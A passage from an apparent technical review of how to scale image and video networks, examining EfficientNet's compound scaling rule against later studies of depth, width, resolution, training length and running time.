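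The stated multipliers imply 3.4 times the FLOPs, but the reported figures rise from 0.4 to 1.8 billion, about 4.5 times. Tan and Le note that rounding can make actual FLOPs differ from the theoretical value. For example, B0 has 16 main blocks of layers in seven stages, and multiplying each stage's count by 1.4 and rounding up would give 26 blocks, or 1.6 times as many. Using 4.5 instead of 3.4 raises the expected gain under even growth to about 1.9 points, still only half of what the network achieved.

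To explain the result without an interaction, the axes would have to saturate very early. If each follows a power law, every doubling of compute on an axis would have to use up nearly 90 percent of the gain still available from that axis, leaving almost nothing after two doublings. But the single-axis sweeps went on to about 80 percent accuracy, roughly a point above the networks in the table. If B0 really started at 77.3, an interaction is therefore the more likely explanation, at least when gains are measured in percentage points.

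The case is weaker with the other published baseline, 76.3 percent. The separate gains then sum to 8.1 points, and the compound network gained 4.8 points where even growth predicts 2.4. For diminishing returns alone to explain that gain, each doubling would have to use up about three quarters of an axis's remaining contribution, which is still fast.

The largest EfficientNets provide a second check. The imagined network with 64 times B0's compute would use about 25 billion FLOPs, between B6 at 19 billion and B7 at 37 billion. With that much compute, the compound rule gives a fairly similar shape, with 3.2 times B0's depth, 1.8 times its width and 2.4 times its resolution. B6 scored 84.0 percent and B7 scored 84.4 percent, so a compound network of 25 billion FLOPs should score about 84.2 percent.

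Adding the three separate gains to a baseline of 77.3 percent gives a prediction of 82.4 percent, almost two points too low. With a baseline of 76.3, the prediction is 84.4, which is nearly right. A one-point change in the baseline moves the prediction two points in the opposite direction because it changes all three gains. If the gains are added in log error instead, the two predictions are 82.0 and 83.5, both too low.

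These estimates suggest some reinforcement between the axes, but they are weak evidence because one disputed baseline figure can remove most of the effect. Three more networks would have allowed a proper test: one with only depth increased 1.4-fold, one with only width increased 1.2-fold and one with only resolution increased 1.3-fold. Together, the three use about as many FLOPs per image as the compound network.

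### The rule, the baseline and the training recipe

Tan and Le present B0 as a separate contribution from the scaling rule. They found it with neural architecture search, in which a program proposes network designs and scores them. The score was accuracy multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{400\ \text{million}}\right)^{-0.07},$$

so a design with twice the FLOPs had to be about 5 percent more accurate, in relative terms, to score the same. Like the MobileNets, B0 filters each channel separately, which takes far fewer operations than the ordinary convolutions in ResNet.

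B0 scored 76.3 percent in the main results with 0.39 billion FLOPs, while ResNet-50 scored 76.0 with 4.1 billion. So B0 had a roughly elevenfold advantage in FLOPs before any scaling. Compound scaling contributed a smaller advantage over enlarging only B0's input images, which reached 79.1 percent at 1.9 billion FLOPs. B1 scored 78.8 percent at 0.70 billion and B2 scored 79.8 at 1.0 billion, so compound scaling should reach 79.1 at a little under 0.8 billion. Enlarging the images alone therefore takes about 2.4 times as many FLOPs.

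Applying compound scaling to ResNet-50, an older network, shows how much the method can do without EfficientNet's new baseline. The scaled ResNet-50 reached 78.8 percent accuracy with 16.7 billion FLOPs. EfficientNet-B1 reached the same accuracy with one twenty-fourth of the computation.

The most quoted comparisons mix these contributions. B7 scored 84.4 percent with 66 million parameters, while GPipe, an earlier network, scored 84.3 percent with 557 million. B4 beat ResNet-50 by 6.3 points at similar FLOPs. When Tan and Le adapted EfficientNets to eight other image datasets, the networks set new records on five of them, with 9.6 times fewer parameters on average. These results show that the combination worked very well, but not how much of the improvement came from scaling the axes together.

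Part of it came from training. The EfficientNet recipe trains for 350 epochs, or passes over the training images, and alters the images along the way with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen distortions. It also includes dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting, and Tan and Le raised the dropout rate from 0.2 for B0 to 0.5 for B7. In *Designing Network Design Spaces*, the retrained versions of B0 to B5 had only 100 epochs and none of these enhancements. Top-1 accuracy, in percent, compares as follows:

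| Network | FLOPs (billions) | Original recipe | Plain recipe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.39 | 76.3 | 75.1 | 1.2 |
| B1 | 0.70 | 78.8 | 75.9 | 2.9 |
| B2 | 1.0 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 3.2 |
| B3 | 1.8 | 81.1 | 77.5 | 3.6 |
| B4 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 78.8 | 3.8 |
| B5 | 9.9 | 83.3 | 78.5 | 4.8 |

Going from B0 to B3 gained 4.8 points with the original training recipe and 2.4 with the plain one. B5, which needs more than twice the FLOPs of B4, was slightly worse than B4 under the plain recipe. The effect of the recipe depends on the size of the network, since the same change in training adds 1.2 points at one end of the family and 4.8 at the other. The scaling rule alone therefore can't explain the gains from going up the EfficientNet family.

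This may also affect the main comparison, because the compound version of B0 has the same FLOPs and accuracy as B3 and appears to be the same network. If it was trained with B3's dropout rate and the single-axis versions with B0's, some of its two-point lead may come from the extra dropout. The retraining experiment can't show whether it does, because it didn't include the single-axis versions, which might have lost as much accuracy as B3 did, or more.

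ResNets also benefit from modern training. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) raised a 200-layer ResNet's accuracy from 79.0 to 82.2 percent by changing only the training, with a recipe close to EfficientNet's. Two small changes to the architecture brought it to 83.4 percent. The 3.2-point gain from training is larger than any lead Tan and Le report for compound scaling over scaling a single axis. Any comparison between an EfficientNet and a ResNet's originally published accuracy therefore includes a difference in training. Comparisons that enlarge one baseline in several ways are much better evidence for the compound scaling rule, even with the doubt about dropout.

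### Proportions from one small network

The rule also assumes that proportions suited to doubling B0's FLOPs still suit a network with almost a hundred times as many. Tan and Le acknowledge that searching around a large network could give better results, but they thought it would take too much compute and never did it. B7's high accuracy therefore doesn't show whether other proportions would have done better with the same compute.

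Small errors in the constants grow as the rule is applied repeatedly. If the grid search had chosen 1.10 for resolution instead of 1.15, the formula at $\phi = 7$ would give 437-pixel images instead of 596. Near the best split, moving a little compute from one axis to another changes accuracy very little, so testing a single doubling barely distinguishes such values. Random variation of a tenth of a point could decide the winner. The paper reports the winning constants but not the accuracies of the alternatives, so it is hard to know how clear the choice was.

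Bello and colleagues object to the starting point, B0, because the architecture search that produced it fixed both the FLOPs budget and the resolution, and they argue that the resolution may have been wrong for the budget. If 224 pixels was too small, the first doubling of FLOPs should go disproportionately to resolution, to correct the imbalance, and later doublings should be more even. The compound rule would instead repeat the correction at every step, and the images would end up too large. Bello and colleagues found that EfficientNets with smaller images gave a better trade-off between accuracy and running time, although running time depends on more than FLOPs.

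The proportions also carry over poorly to networks smaller than B0, which a developer could in principle get by making $\phi$ negative. In *Model Rubik's Cube*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2020) derived a series of smaller models from B0 under limits on FLOPs and found that resolution and depth mattered more than width at these sizes. They fitted their own shrinking formula to these models, and it gave much better ImageNet results than Tan and Le's rule with a negative $\phi$.

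## Later tests on convolutional networks: running time and training length

Tan and Le compared their enlarged networks at equal FLOPs, but they reported only one result for each and may have trained them with different amounts of dropout. Two more careful studies followed in 2021. One repeated the comparison with several training runs per network, and the other varied how long the networks trained. Both also measured running time and found that it depends on much more than FLOPs.

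### Three networks under one recipe

Dollár and colleagues at Facebook started from EfficientNet-B0 and two RegNets of about 0.5 billion FLOPs each. RegNets, introduced in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, are so regular that about six numbers describe one, compared with about thirty for an EfficientNet. RegNetY's blocks resemble a ResNet's, while RegNetZ's are closer to EfficientNet's. They trained all sizes with essentially the same recipe and averaged each reported accuracy over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.18 points.

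Growing depth, width and resolution together gave higher accuracy than growing any one dimension alone for all three networks. For B0, which was enlarged up to tenfold in FLOPs, it also beat growing any two. The advantage of compound scaling therefore holds with repeated runs and a shared recipe.

Results with the shared recipe also partly settle the doubt about dropout. With the plain recipe in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, accuracy rose by only 3.4 points from B0 to B5. Dollár and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs, but they used stronger image distortions and other refinements, and accuracy rose by 6.5 points, from 76.4 to 82.9 percent, compared with 7.0 points in the original results. Larger EfficientNets evidently need a strong training recipe, but the same recipe can be used for every size.

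Their tables also help identify the disputed baseline. They list accuracies from two versions of the EfficientNet paper, in which B0 went from 76.3 to 77.3 percent and B3 from 81.1 to 81.7. The main comparison lists the compound-scaled B0 at 81.1, B3's earlier figure, so the matching baseline is probably B0's earlier figure, 76.3. With that baseline, the evidence for an interaction between the axes is weaker than it would be with 77.3.

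The search for the best ratios seems to have been unnecessary. Dollár and colleagues gave each dimension an equal share of the growth in FLOPs, on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of FLOPs multiplies depth by 1.26 and both width and resolution by 1.12, compared with 1.2 for depth, 1.1 for width and 1.15 for resolution in the original rule. Accuracy and running time were close to those of the original EfficientNets. However, the two rules are not very far apart at ten times B0's compute, where the equal-share rule gives images of about 329 pixels and the original rule about 367. At B7's size the images would be 479 and 596 pixels, but the comparison didn't include models that large.

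### Almost any mix will do

To see how much the proportions matter, Dollár and colleagues defined a family of scaling rules with one adjustable number. Call it $q$, the share of the growth in log FLOPs that goes to width. Depth and resolution divide the rest equally. When FLOPs grow by a factor of $s$, the multipliers are

$$\text{depth: } s^{(1-q)/2}, \qquad \text{width: } s^{q/2}, \qquad \text{resolution: } s^{(1-q)/4}.$$

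Setting $q$ to 1/3 gives the even split, and setting it to 1 scales only width. On B0, all the mixes they tested with $q$ below 1 had similar accuracy and clearly beat scaling width alone, especially at larger sizes. They chose $q = 0.8$. At ten times the FLOPs, this makes the network 2.5 times as wide but adds only 26 percent more layers and makes each side of the image 12 percent longer.

Such small additions can close most of the gap even in the additive model, which has no interaction between axes. Suppose all three axes have an exponent of 0.5, and scaling could remove a loss of 1.5 through width and 1 through each of the others, for a starting total of 3.5. Tenfold growth lowers the total to 2.47 with width alone, and to 2.38 with either the mostly-width rule or the even split. The best split, at a $q$ of about 0.57, reaches 2.34. The two mixes lie on either side of it, where the loss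 changes slowly.

Scaling width alone worked better on the RegNets than on EfficientNet-B0. RegNet layers divide the channels into groups and mix only the channels within each group, and Dollár and colleagues enlarged the groups along with the width. The corresponding layers in EfficientNet filter each channel separately, so extra width adds no mixing there. When the researchers gave the RegNets single-channel groups too, scaling width alone did worse. The disadvantage of single-axis scaling therefore depends partly on how a given design adds width.

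The mostly-width rule also has a small drawback. The table compares the top-1 accuracy, in percent, of two original EfficientNets with that of B0 enlarged by this rule, after 100, 200 and 400 epochs of training.

| Network | FLOPs (billions) | Minutes per epoch | 100 epochs | 200 epochs | 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | 4.4 | 19.2 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| B0, mostly width | 4.1 | 11.1 | 81.6 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
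| B5 | 10.3 | 40.8 | 82.9 | 83.3 | not listed |
| B0, mostly width | 16.2 | 25.8 | 82.6 | 83.2 | not listed |

At about 4 billion FLOPs, the mostly-width network is a few tenths of a point less accurate than B4, but it nearly matches B4 by 400 epochs. The larger mostly-width network needs 57 percent more FLOPs than B5 and is still slightly less accurate. The claim that the mix hardly matters for accuracy therefore holds better for growth of around tenfold than for fortyfold. At both sizes, the mostly-width network takes around 40 percent less time to train.

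### Why wider networks run faster

The difference in time comes from activations, the numbers that the convolutional layers output. A layer with $w$ channels on an $r$-by-$r$ grid outputs $wr^2$ of them, so a stage of $d$ layers outputs $dwr^2$. Its FLOPs are proportional to $dw^2r^2$. Doubling the width quadruples the FLOPs but only doubles the activations, while doubling the resolution quadruples both.

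The first stage of ResNet-18 has $4 \times 64 \times 56^2$, or about 0.8 million, activations. Doubling its width gives 1.6 million. Quadrupling its depth or doubling its resolution gives 3.2 million, for the same 1.85 billion FLOPs. The gap widens as networks grow:

| Way of scaling | Growth in activations | At 4 times the FLOPs | At 100 times the FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth or resolution alone | $s$ | 4.0 | 100 |
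| Even split | $s^{5/6}$ | 3.2 | 46 |
| Mostly width ($q = 0.8$) | $s^{0.6}$ | 2.3 | 16 |
| Width alone | $s^{0.5}$ | 2.0 | 10 |

The number of activations affects running time because a graphics processor (GPU) can usually do arithmetic faster than it can move numbers in and out of memory. It has to write each activation to memory and read it back for the next layer. If memory traffic is what limits speed, a network with fewer activations can finish sooner even if it uses more FLOPs.

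Dollár and colleagues enlarged EfficientNet-B0 in four ways, by factors of up to 100, and timed one epoch of ImageNet training on eight GPUs. Across these networks, running time had a correlation of 0.99 with activations, 0.81 with FLOPs and 0.56 with parameters. FLOPs predicted time well among networks enlarged by the same rule, which helps explain why a study of a single rule might not notice that they predict it less well across rules. The correlation with activations fell to 0.95 when they pooled different families of networks, and some very large networks ran slower than expected from their activations because arithmetic had become the bottleneck.

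A network with more FLOPs can train faster than one with fewer. A RegNetY with 15.5 billion FLOPs took 16.4 minutes per epoch, while EfficientNet-B4, with 4.4 billion, took 19.2 minutes. The RegNetY was also more accurate after 200 epochs, at 83.2 percent against 82.6 percent. A comparison between networks with equal FLOPs would not have paired these two.

The preference for width does not carry over to all hardware. *ISyNet* (2021), which presents a family of networks for a specialised AI chip, measured how accuracy and running time changed with depth and with width. Depth gave the better trade-off on that chip. The paper then scaled depth alone, by different factors in different stages, and reports a better trade-off than with compound scaling. It left resolution out because other tasks often come with their own image sizes. Because the scaling factors also differ between stages, the comparison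 with compound scaling does not isolate the effect of scaling one dimension instead of three.

### Scaling a small network or searching for a large one

RegNets are simple enough to search directly at the target size, so researchers can test how much accuracy is lost by scaling up a smaller network instead. Dollár and colleagues sampled 32 random RegNets of about 4 billion FLOPs, trained each for 100 epochs and kept the best. They compared it with a 0.5-billion-FLOP RegNet enlarged eightfold by the mostly-width rule. After 400 epochs, the searched RegNetY scored 82.3 percent and the scaled one 81.7 percent. For RegNetZ, the scores were 83.1 and 83.0 percent.

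Much of the 0.6-point gap for RegNetY seems to come from image size. In a separate search that kept the images at 224 pixels, the best network scored 81.9 percent, only 0.2 points above the scaled one. The networks found by search also had fewer blocks in the last stage, where blocks have the most parameters, so they had 22 million parameters instead of 36 million. A rule that multiplies every stage by the same factor can't adjust the last stage separately.

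Searching directly at 16 billion FLOPs would have taken a lot of computation, so the compromise was to search at 4 billion FLOPs and enlarge the resulting RegNetY fourfold. This network reached 83.4 percent accuracy, compared with 83.1 percent for a 0.5-billion-FLOP network enlarged 32-fold. The choice of starting network seems to matter less as networks grow, however, since the gap between the best and worst families shrank from 2.2 percentage points at 0.5 billion FLOPs to 0.8 at 16 billion.

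### Training length can reverse the ranking

Bello and colleagues, most of them at Google, found that the effect of changing a network's dimensions can depend on how long it trains. They used ResNets with two small modern additions, chosen from a grid of five widths (a quarter to twice the standard), seven depths (26 to 400 layers) and five image sizes (128 to 448 pixels). They trained these networks for 350 epochs and scored them on a held-out 2 percent of the ImageNet training images.

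Error fell roughly as a power law in FLOPs among the smaller networks, and it made little difference whether the FLOPs came from depth, width or resolution. The power law no longer held for larger networks, and those with the same FLOPs could differ widely in accuracy. These results fit the finding that the mix hardly matters, but only up to a certain network size.

They then enlarged a 101-layer ResNet either in depth, to 200, 300 or 400 layers, or in width, to 1.5 or 2 times the original. They trained each version at four image sizes and for three training lengths, and compared accuracy against training time on Google's TPU chips.

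| Training length | Better axis at equal running time |
|---|---|
| 10 epochs | Width |
| 100 epochs | Depends on image size |
| 350 epochs | Depth, by a large margin |

At 350 epochs, widening the network sometimes lowered its accuracy. Bello and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and suggest that width is more prone to it than depth because it adds more parameters. The difference in parameters is moderate. In their final family, going from 101 to 420 layers at a fixed image size multiplies the FLOPs by about 3.8 and triples the parameters, from 64 to 192 million. Getting the same increase in FLOPs through width would multiply the parameters by roughly 3.8. Depth adds fewer parameters because most of the new layers go into the middle stages, where layers are smaller than in the last stage.

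The reversal is a crossover, so changing the scale of measurement cannot remove it. Its cause is less certain, because the experiment changed more than the number of epochs. For 10 and 100 epochs, Bello and colleagues used only basic image distortions and no dropout. For 350 epochs, they added several kinds of regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting) and gave wider networks more of it. The dropout rate was 0.25 at standard width, 0.6 at 1.5 times the width and 0.75 at double width. They chose these rates from preliminary experiments, so the wide networks presumably needed them. Still, rates that were too high for particular networks might explain some of the disadvantage of width.

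Changing training length and regularisation together was reasonable, because longer training without regularisation can lower accuracy. Lengthening the training of a 200-layer ResNet to 350 epochs before adding any regularisation reduced its accuracy from 79.3 to 78.8 percent. The effect of changing one regularisation method also depends on which others are in use, so testing a change alone can be misleading. Reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.0 point when weight decay was the only regularisation, but raised it by 0.5 points when three other methods were present.

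Longer training does not always hurt wide networks. In the EfficientNet comparison above, B4 led the mostly-width network by 0.4 points after 100 epochs, 0.3 after 200 and 0.1 after 400. If anything, the wider network benefited more from the extra training, even though it had almost twice as many parameters. But its 36 million parameters were fewer than those of any network in the experiment on training length. Width probably becomes a problem only when a network is large for its dataset and sees the same images many times. Bello and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work in which researchers trained very wide ResNets for about 40 epochs on 300 million images.

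Comparing models by running time also affects these results. If running time tracks activations on TPUs as it does on GPUs, a deeper model runs more slowly than a wider one with the same FLOPs. Depth still did better at 350 epochs, so its lead would be larger at equal FLOPs. Width's advantage at 10 epochs is harder to interpret because it might be partly due to speed.

### Smaller images and faster networks

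The grid also showed diminishing returns from images larger than 320 pixels. Bello and colleagues therefore recommended raising resolution more slowly than EfficientNet does, and scaling depth where overfitting is a danger and width otherwise. Their own family, ResNet-RS, still scales jointly, but along two axes instead of three. It keeps the width fixed and goes from 50 layers with 160-pixel images to 420 layers with 320-pixel images.

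Across the full range of model sizes, resolution contributes almost the same share of the growth in FLOPs in ResNet-RS as in EfficientNet. FLOPs rise about 28-fold from the smallest ResNet-RS to the largest. Larger images account for a factor of four, or 42 percent of the growth on a log scale, compared with about 43 percent for EfficientNet. ResNet-RS starts with smaller images for its compute, and its resolution grows more slowly only towards the top, where it contributes about 31 percent of the last fourfold increase in FLOPs. This suggests that EfficientNet's images were too large for its FLOPs partly because of where the family started, which is the objection Bello and colleagues raised about B0.

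ResNet-RS networks train 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast as EfficientNets of similar accuracy on TPUs, and 2.1 to 3.3 times as fast on GPUs. At 84.0 percent accuracy, the figures are:

| | ResNet-RS-350 | EfficientNet-B6 |
|---|---|---|
| Image size (pixels) | 256 | 528 |
| Parameters (millions) | 164 | 43 |
| FLOPs (billions) | 69 | 38 |
| Time per TPU training step (seconds) | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| TPU memory (gigabytes) | 7.3 | 16.6 |

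The ResNet has nearly four times the parameters and 1.8 times the FLOPs, yet takes about a third of the time and less than half the memory. EfficientNet's FLOPs here are twice the 19 billion in the original paper because Bello and colleagues count a multiply and an add as two operations. They count this way for both families, so the FLOPs ratio is valid, but their ResNet figures are not directly comparable with EfficientNet's original ones.

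The scaling rule doesn't explain most of this speed-up. EfficientNet's blocks do little arithmetic for each number they move, so they run slowly on these chips at any size. Bello and colleagues also trained EfficientNets with smaller images but the same depth and width, which is a fairer test of the rule. These networks improved on the originals, but ResNet-RS still outperformed them.

### Two pitfalls, and two studies that seem to disagree

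Bello and colleagues name two mistakes in designing scaling rules. The first is to extrapolate from small networks or short training. Tan and Le derived their proportions from a small network, and most of the experiments behind the RegNets lasted only 10 epochs, the length at which width looked best. The second is to extrapolate from a single starting network, which may have the wrong shape. *ScaleNet* (2022) similarly criticizes later scaling rules because researchers search for proportions only at the first doubling, and so learn nothing about how the best proportions change at later doublings.

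As a remedy, Bello and colleagues suggest training a few networks of different widths, depths and image sizes for the full number of epochs. This takes more compute per network than a small search, but they argue that skipping the architecture search makes up for it.

Dollár and colleagues recommend scaling mostly width, while Bello and colleagues recommend depth, because they were optimising for different things. Dollár and colleagues found that many mixes had similar accuracy at the same FLOPs, and chose the one that ran fastest. Bello and colleagues worked with larger networks and longer training, where width was no longer as accurate. A developer following either study would grow at least two dimensions and choose the main one to suit the actual training length and hardware. The exact ratios do not matter much at moderate sizes.

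The evidence is mixed on whether separate sweeps predict joint results. An even split needs no sweeps and did about as well as searched proportions, so there may be little to predict for moderate growth. The reversal with training length is a stronger reason for caution, because separate sweeps of width and depth at 10 epochs would point to the wrong axis for a 350-epoch run, and more data points would not reduce the error. The grid in *Revisiting ResNets* covers the kinds of networks needed to measure interactions between width, depth and resolution directly, but Bello and colleagues report the results as accuracy charts and don't test whether the gains add up.

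### EfficientNet's revised rule

In *EfficientNetV2*, Tan and Le (2021) revised their own EfficientNet scaling rule. They kept compound scaling but capped images at 480 pixels, because larger ones used too much memory and slowed training. They also stopped scaling every stage equally, which they called "sub-optimal." Instead, they added more layers to the later stages, a change they describe as a heuristic.

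EfficientNet-B6 was slightly more accurate when it trained on smaller images, scoring 84.6 percent with 380-pixel images and 84.3 percent with 512-pixel ones. It also processed up to 2.2 times as many of the smaller images per second. A new medium-sized network, EfficientNetV2-M, matched B7 under the same training settings, at 85.1 percent against 85.0. It used 24 billion FLOPs instead of 38 billion and took 13 hours to train instead of 54. Tan and Le had also run a new architecture search, with faster types of layer, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the revised scaling rule.

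One of their smaller experiments bears more directly on one-axis sweeps. They trained a network at three image sizes with three strengths of random image distortion, and averaged three runs for each combination. Top-1 accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Distortion strength | 128 pixels | 192 pixels | 300 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.3 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| 10 | 78.0 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| 15 | 77.7 | 81.5 | 83.2 |

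Weak distortion works best for small images and strong distortion for large ones, which is another crossover. Increasing resolution from 128 to 300 pixels would gain 4.2 points at strength 5, 5.5 points at strength 15, and 4.9 points with the best strength for each size. Sweeps that hold the training settings fixed can therefore overstate or understate the benefit of scaling an axis by more than half a point.

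### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use compound scaling for convolutional networks. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) adopts Tan and Le's strategy, increasing depth and width together in a family of ResNets that ranges from ten thousand to a hundred million parameters. Other recent work compares particular dimensions, although usually in only one or two network designs.

Two papers from 2026 concern depth. In *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, a baseline image classifier scored 80.2 percent, and two wider, shallower versions with the same number of parameters scored 0.7 and 1.5 points lower. Networks with equal parameter counts can differ in FLOPs and running time, so this result supports depth only for developers who care about model size. *The Effective Depth Paradox* compares eight networks from three families on CIFAR-10 and concludes that extra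 depth helps mainly when the architecture makes deep networks easy to train. This agrees with what He and colleagues found about shortcut connections in 2015, though the paper limits its claim to those three families and that dataset.

*Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies lower resolution as a way to make networks smaller. It reports that shrinking ResNet-50's input images gives combinations of resource use and accuracy that uniformly shrinking the network can't reach. It also applies both methods together to RegSeg, a network that labels every pixel in street scenes.

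The most detailed recent test comes from medical imaging. In *MedNeXt-v2*, Roy, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2025) enlarged a 52-layer network that outlines organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans. They trained it on 18,000 CT scans, then adapted it to six other datasets. They measured performance with the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted outline matches the expert's exactly. The network processes one cube of the scan at a time, and they tried doubling the network's width or making the cube 1.5 times as long on each side.

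| Version | Parameters (millions) | Mean Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | 62 | 82.95 |
| Width × 2 | 247 | 82.74 |
| Cube side × 1.5 | 62 | 83.70 |

Doubling the width slightly lowered the average score, despite requiring far more compute in both stages of training. The larger cube covers about 3.4 times the volume, but Roy and colleagues used it only in the second, shorter stage. Nearly all of the larger cube's benefit came from two of the six datasets, children's CT scans and dental scans, which gained about 2.5 points each. The score on brain tumours fell by 0.9 points. A larger cube includes more of the surrounding anatomy at the same level of detail, so it is not quite the same as higher resolution. In one dental example, including more of the jaw helped the network outline a tooth near the edge of the cube.

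Roy and colleagues suspect that existing medical datasets may be too small to justify much larger networks, which would be consistent with wide ResNets overfitting on ImageNet. They call their network compound-scaled, but they kept the depth at 52 layers and did not train a version with both the extra width and the larger cube. The wider network might therefore have made better use of the additional context.

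## Building a joint rule from one-axis experiments

To test question (b), a researcher has to enlarge several axes at once based on one-axis experiments, then train the resulting network and measure its performance. Feichtenhofer (2020) grew a video classifier this way in *X3D*, measuring every axis again after each small step. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023) measured each axis around a single large network in *Getting ViT in Shape*, then extrapolated to shapes they had not yet trained.

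### X3D: one doubling at a time

Feichtenhofer started with X2D, a convolutional network that takes a single 112-pixel video frame and uses 21 million FLOPs. X2D correctly classified 47.75 percent of the validation videos in Kinetics-400, a dataset with about 240,000 training videos showing 400 kinds of human action.

The network could grow along six axes: frame rate, clip duration (which also raises the frame rate somewhat), resolution, depth, width and bottleneck width. Bottleneck width is the number of channels in the middle layer of each block. Extra channels there add little computation because that layer filters each channel separately.

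At each step, Feichtenhofer trained six versions of the current network, each with a different axis enlarged enough to roughly double the FLOPs. For example, one version had about 1.41 times the resolution and another had about 2.2 times the depth. The most accurate version became the starting point for the next step.

| Steps | Axis enlarged | FLOPs afterwards (billions) | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
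| 1 | Bottleneck width | 0.04 | 55.0 |
| 2–5 | Frame rate, resolution, depth, duration | 0.60 | 68.6 |
| 6–7 | Frame rate and duration | 1.96 | 72.9 |
| 8 | Resolution | 4.73 | 74.6 |
| 9–10 | Resolution, depth | 18.4 | 76.8 |
| 11 | Width | 35.8 | 78.4 |
| 12–13 | Frame rate, depth | 143.5 | 80.0 |

(After step 7, the clip was shortened slightly to keep the network under 2 billion FLOPs.)

Although almost every step changed a single axis, the result is a jointly scaled network. After step 11, it took 16 frames instead of one, at 312 pixels instead of 112. It had five times as many blocks and 1.3 to 1.5 times as many channels, depending on the stage. Width grew least, whereas Dollár and colleagues recommended scaling mostly width for image classifiers.

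In the additive model, this procedure finds the best split that whole doublings allow. In the earlier example, $L = x^{-0.5} + y^{-0.5} + 1$, doubling $x$ from $x = y = 1$ lowers $L$ by 0.29. Doubling $x$ again would lower it by only 0.21, while doubling $y$ would lower it by 0.29, so the next doubling should go to $y$. Four doublings lead to the even split, $x = y = 4$, without any joint experiment.

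Like the adaptive plan that Frey and colleagues defended, stepwise growth can handle many interactions. It can fail when two changes help only in combination, because neither would be chosen on its own. For example, larger frames may be useless without more layers.

Depth was the least useful axis in the first step, raising accuracy to only 51.3 percent, but the most useful in the fourth, just after resolution had grown. Feichtenhofer finds this order intuitive, since extra layers let the network cover more of a larger frame. That would be an interaction between depth and resolution, but the additive model could also produce this order, because some of the easiest gains from the other axes had already been made by the fourth step.

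Five steps took 30 training runs. A full grid with just two values on each of six axes would take 64, and EfficientNet's grid search also grows exponentially with the number of axes. But each step takes twice the compute of the one before, so the last step uses about half of the total. If all runs are equally long, reaching a given size takes about twelve times the compute of training the final network once. This was feasible because the networks were small. Feichtenhofer says the first 30 runs took less than a twenty-fifth of the operations needed to train one large video network of the time.

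An X3D network with 11 million parameters came within 0.7 points of SlowFast, a leading video network, using 4.8 times fewer FLOPs. Feichtenhofer also extended three EfficientNets to video, and X3D networks beat them by 1.9, 2.2 and 2.3 points with roughly 20 to 30 percent fewer FLOPs. However, the EfficientNets' proportions came from experiments on photographs, and the video versions applied the same scaling coefficients to space and time. The comparison therefore shows the value of measuring the axes on the actual task, but not whether stepwise growth beats a joint search on that task.

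X3D therefore succeeds on the looser version of question (b), which only requires one-axis experiments to identify a good direction. It never used them to predict results more than one doubling away. A developer who can afford only one large training run needs a method that extrapolates much further.

### SoViT: a formula for each axis

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, developed such a method for vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers. The tokens pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which lets tokens exchange information, and a small two-layer network called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Width $w$ is the length of each token's list, depth $d$ is the number of blocks, and MLP size $m$ is the number of hidden units in each MLP. The blocks have about $d(4w^2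 + 2wm)$ parameters in total.

For one axis $k$ with value $x_k$, they assume that loss follows

$$f_k(x_k, t) = \alpha_k x_k^{-a_k} + \left(\beta_k x_k^{b_k} + \xi_k\right) t^{-c} + \varepsilon_k .$$

Here $t$ is the compute for the whole training run, not for one image, and the other letters are positive constants. The first term shrinks as the axis grows. The second covers the loss from limited training: with $t$ fixed, a larger network can process fewer images, so this term grows with $x_k$. Loss therefore falls and then rises as the axis is enlarged. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value,

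$$x_k^* = \left(\frac{\alpha_k a_k\, t^{c}}{\beta_k b_k}\right)^{1/(a_k+b_k)} \propto t^{s_k}, \qquad s_k = \frac{c}{a_k+b_k} .$$

The scaling exponent $s_k$ is what the one-axis experiments have to measure. To justify fitting the axes separately, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point to an additive loss for all of them:

$$f(x,t) = \sum_k \alpha_k x_k^{-a_k} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k^{b_k} t^{-c} + \xi t^{-c} + \varepsilon .$$

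If every axis but one stays fixed, the other axes' terms are constants or constants times $t^{-c}$. They can be absorbed into $\varepsilon_k$ and $\xi_k$, which leaves exactly the one-axis formula. The separate formulas are therefore consistent with a single joint loss, but only experiments can show whether real networks have that loss.

### The star sweep and the grid sweep

The star sweep was centred on a very large network of about 1.6 billion parameters, with width 1,968, depth 40 and MLP size 6,144. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried six smaller values on each axis while holding the other two at the centre: widths from 608 to 1,648, depths from 8 to 24 and MLP sizes from 1,088 to 3,072. They trained each network for three lengths, on 64, 128 or 256 million images. They measured loss as 10-shot ImageNet error, the error of a simple linear classifier fitted to the network's outputs using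 ten labelled images per category.

The centre was made large so that the fixed axes would not become bottlenecks. If the loss were perfectly additive, this precaution would be unnecessary, because a small fixed axis would only add a constant to the loss. A large centre guards against one kind of interaction, in which a small fixed axis limits the gain from scaling another, as when a narrow network gains little from extra depth.

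The resulting exponents were 0.22 for width, 0.45 for depth and 0.6 for MLP size. They barely changed when 5 or 25 labelled images per category were used instead of 10, though the other fitted constants did. For captioning images and answering questions about them, the exponents were 0.25, 0.49 and 0.62, although the best small network for that task had a different shape. Depth should therefore grow faster than width in ViTs, whereas *The Depth Delusion* (2026) derives the opposite order for language models.

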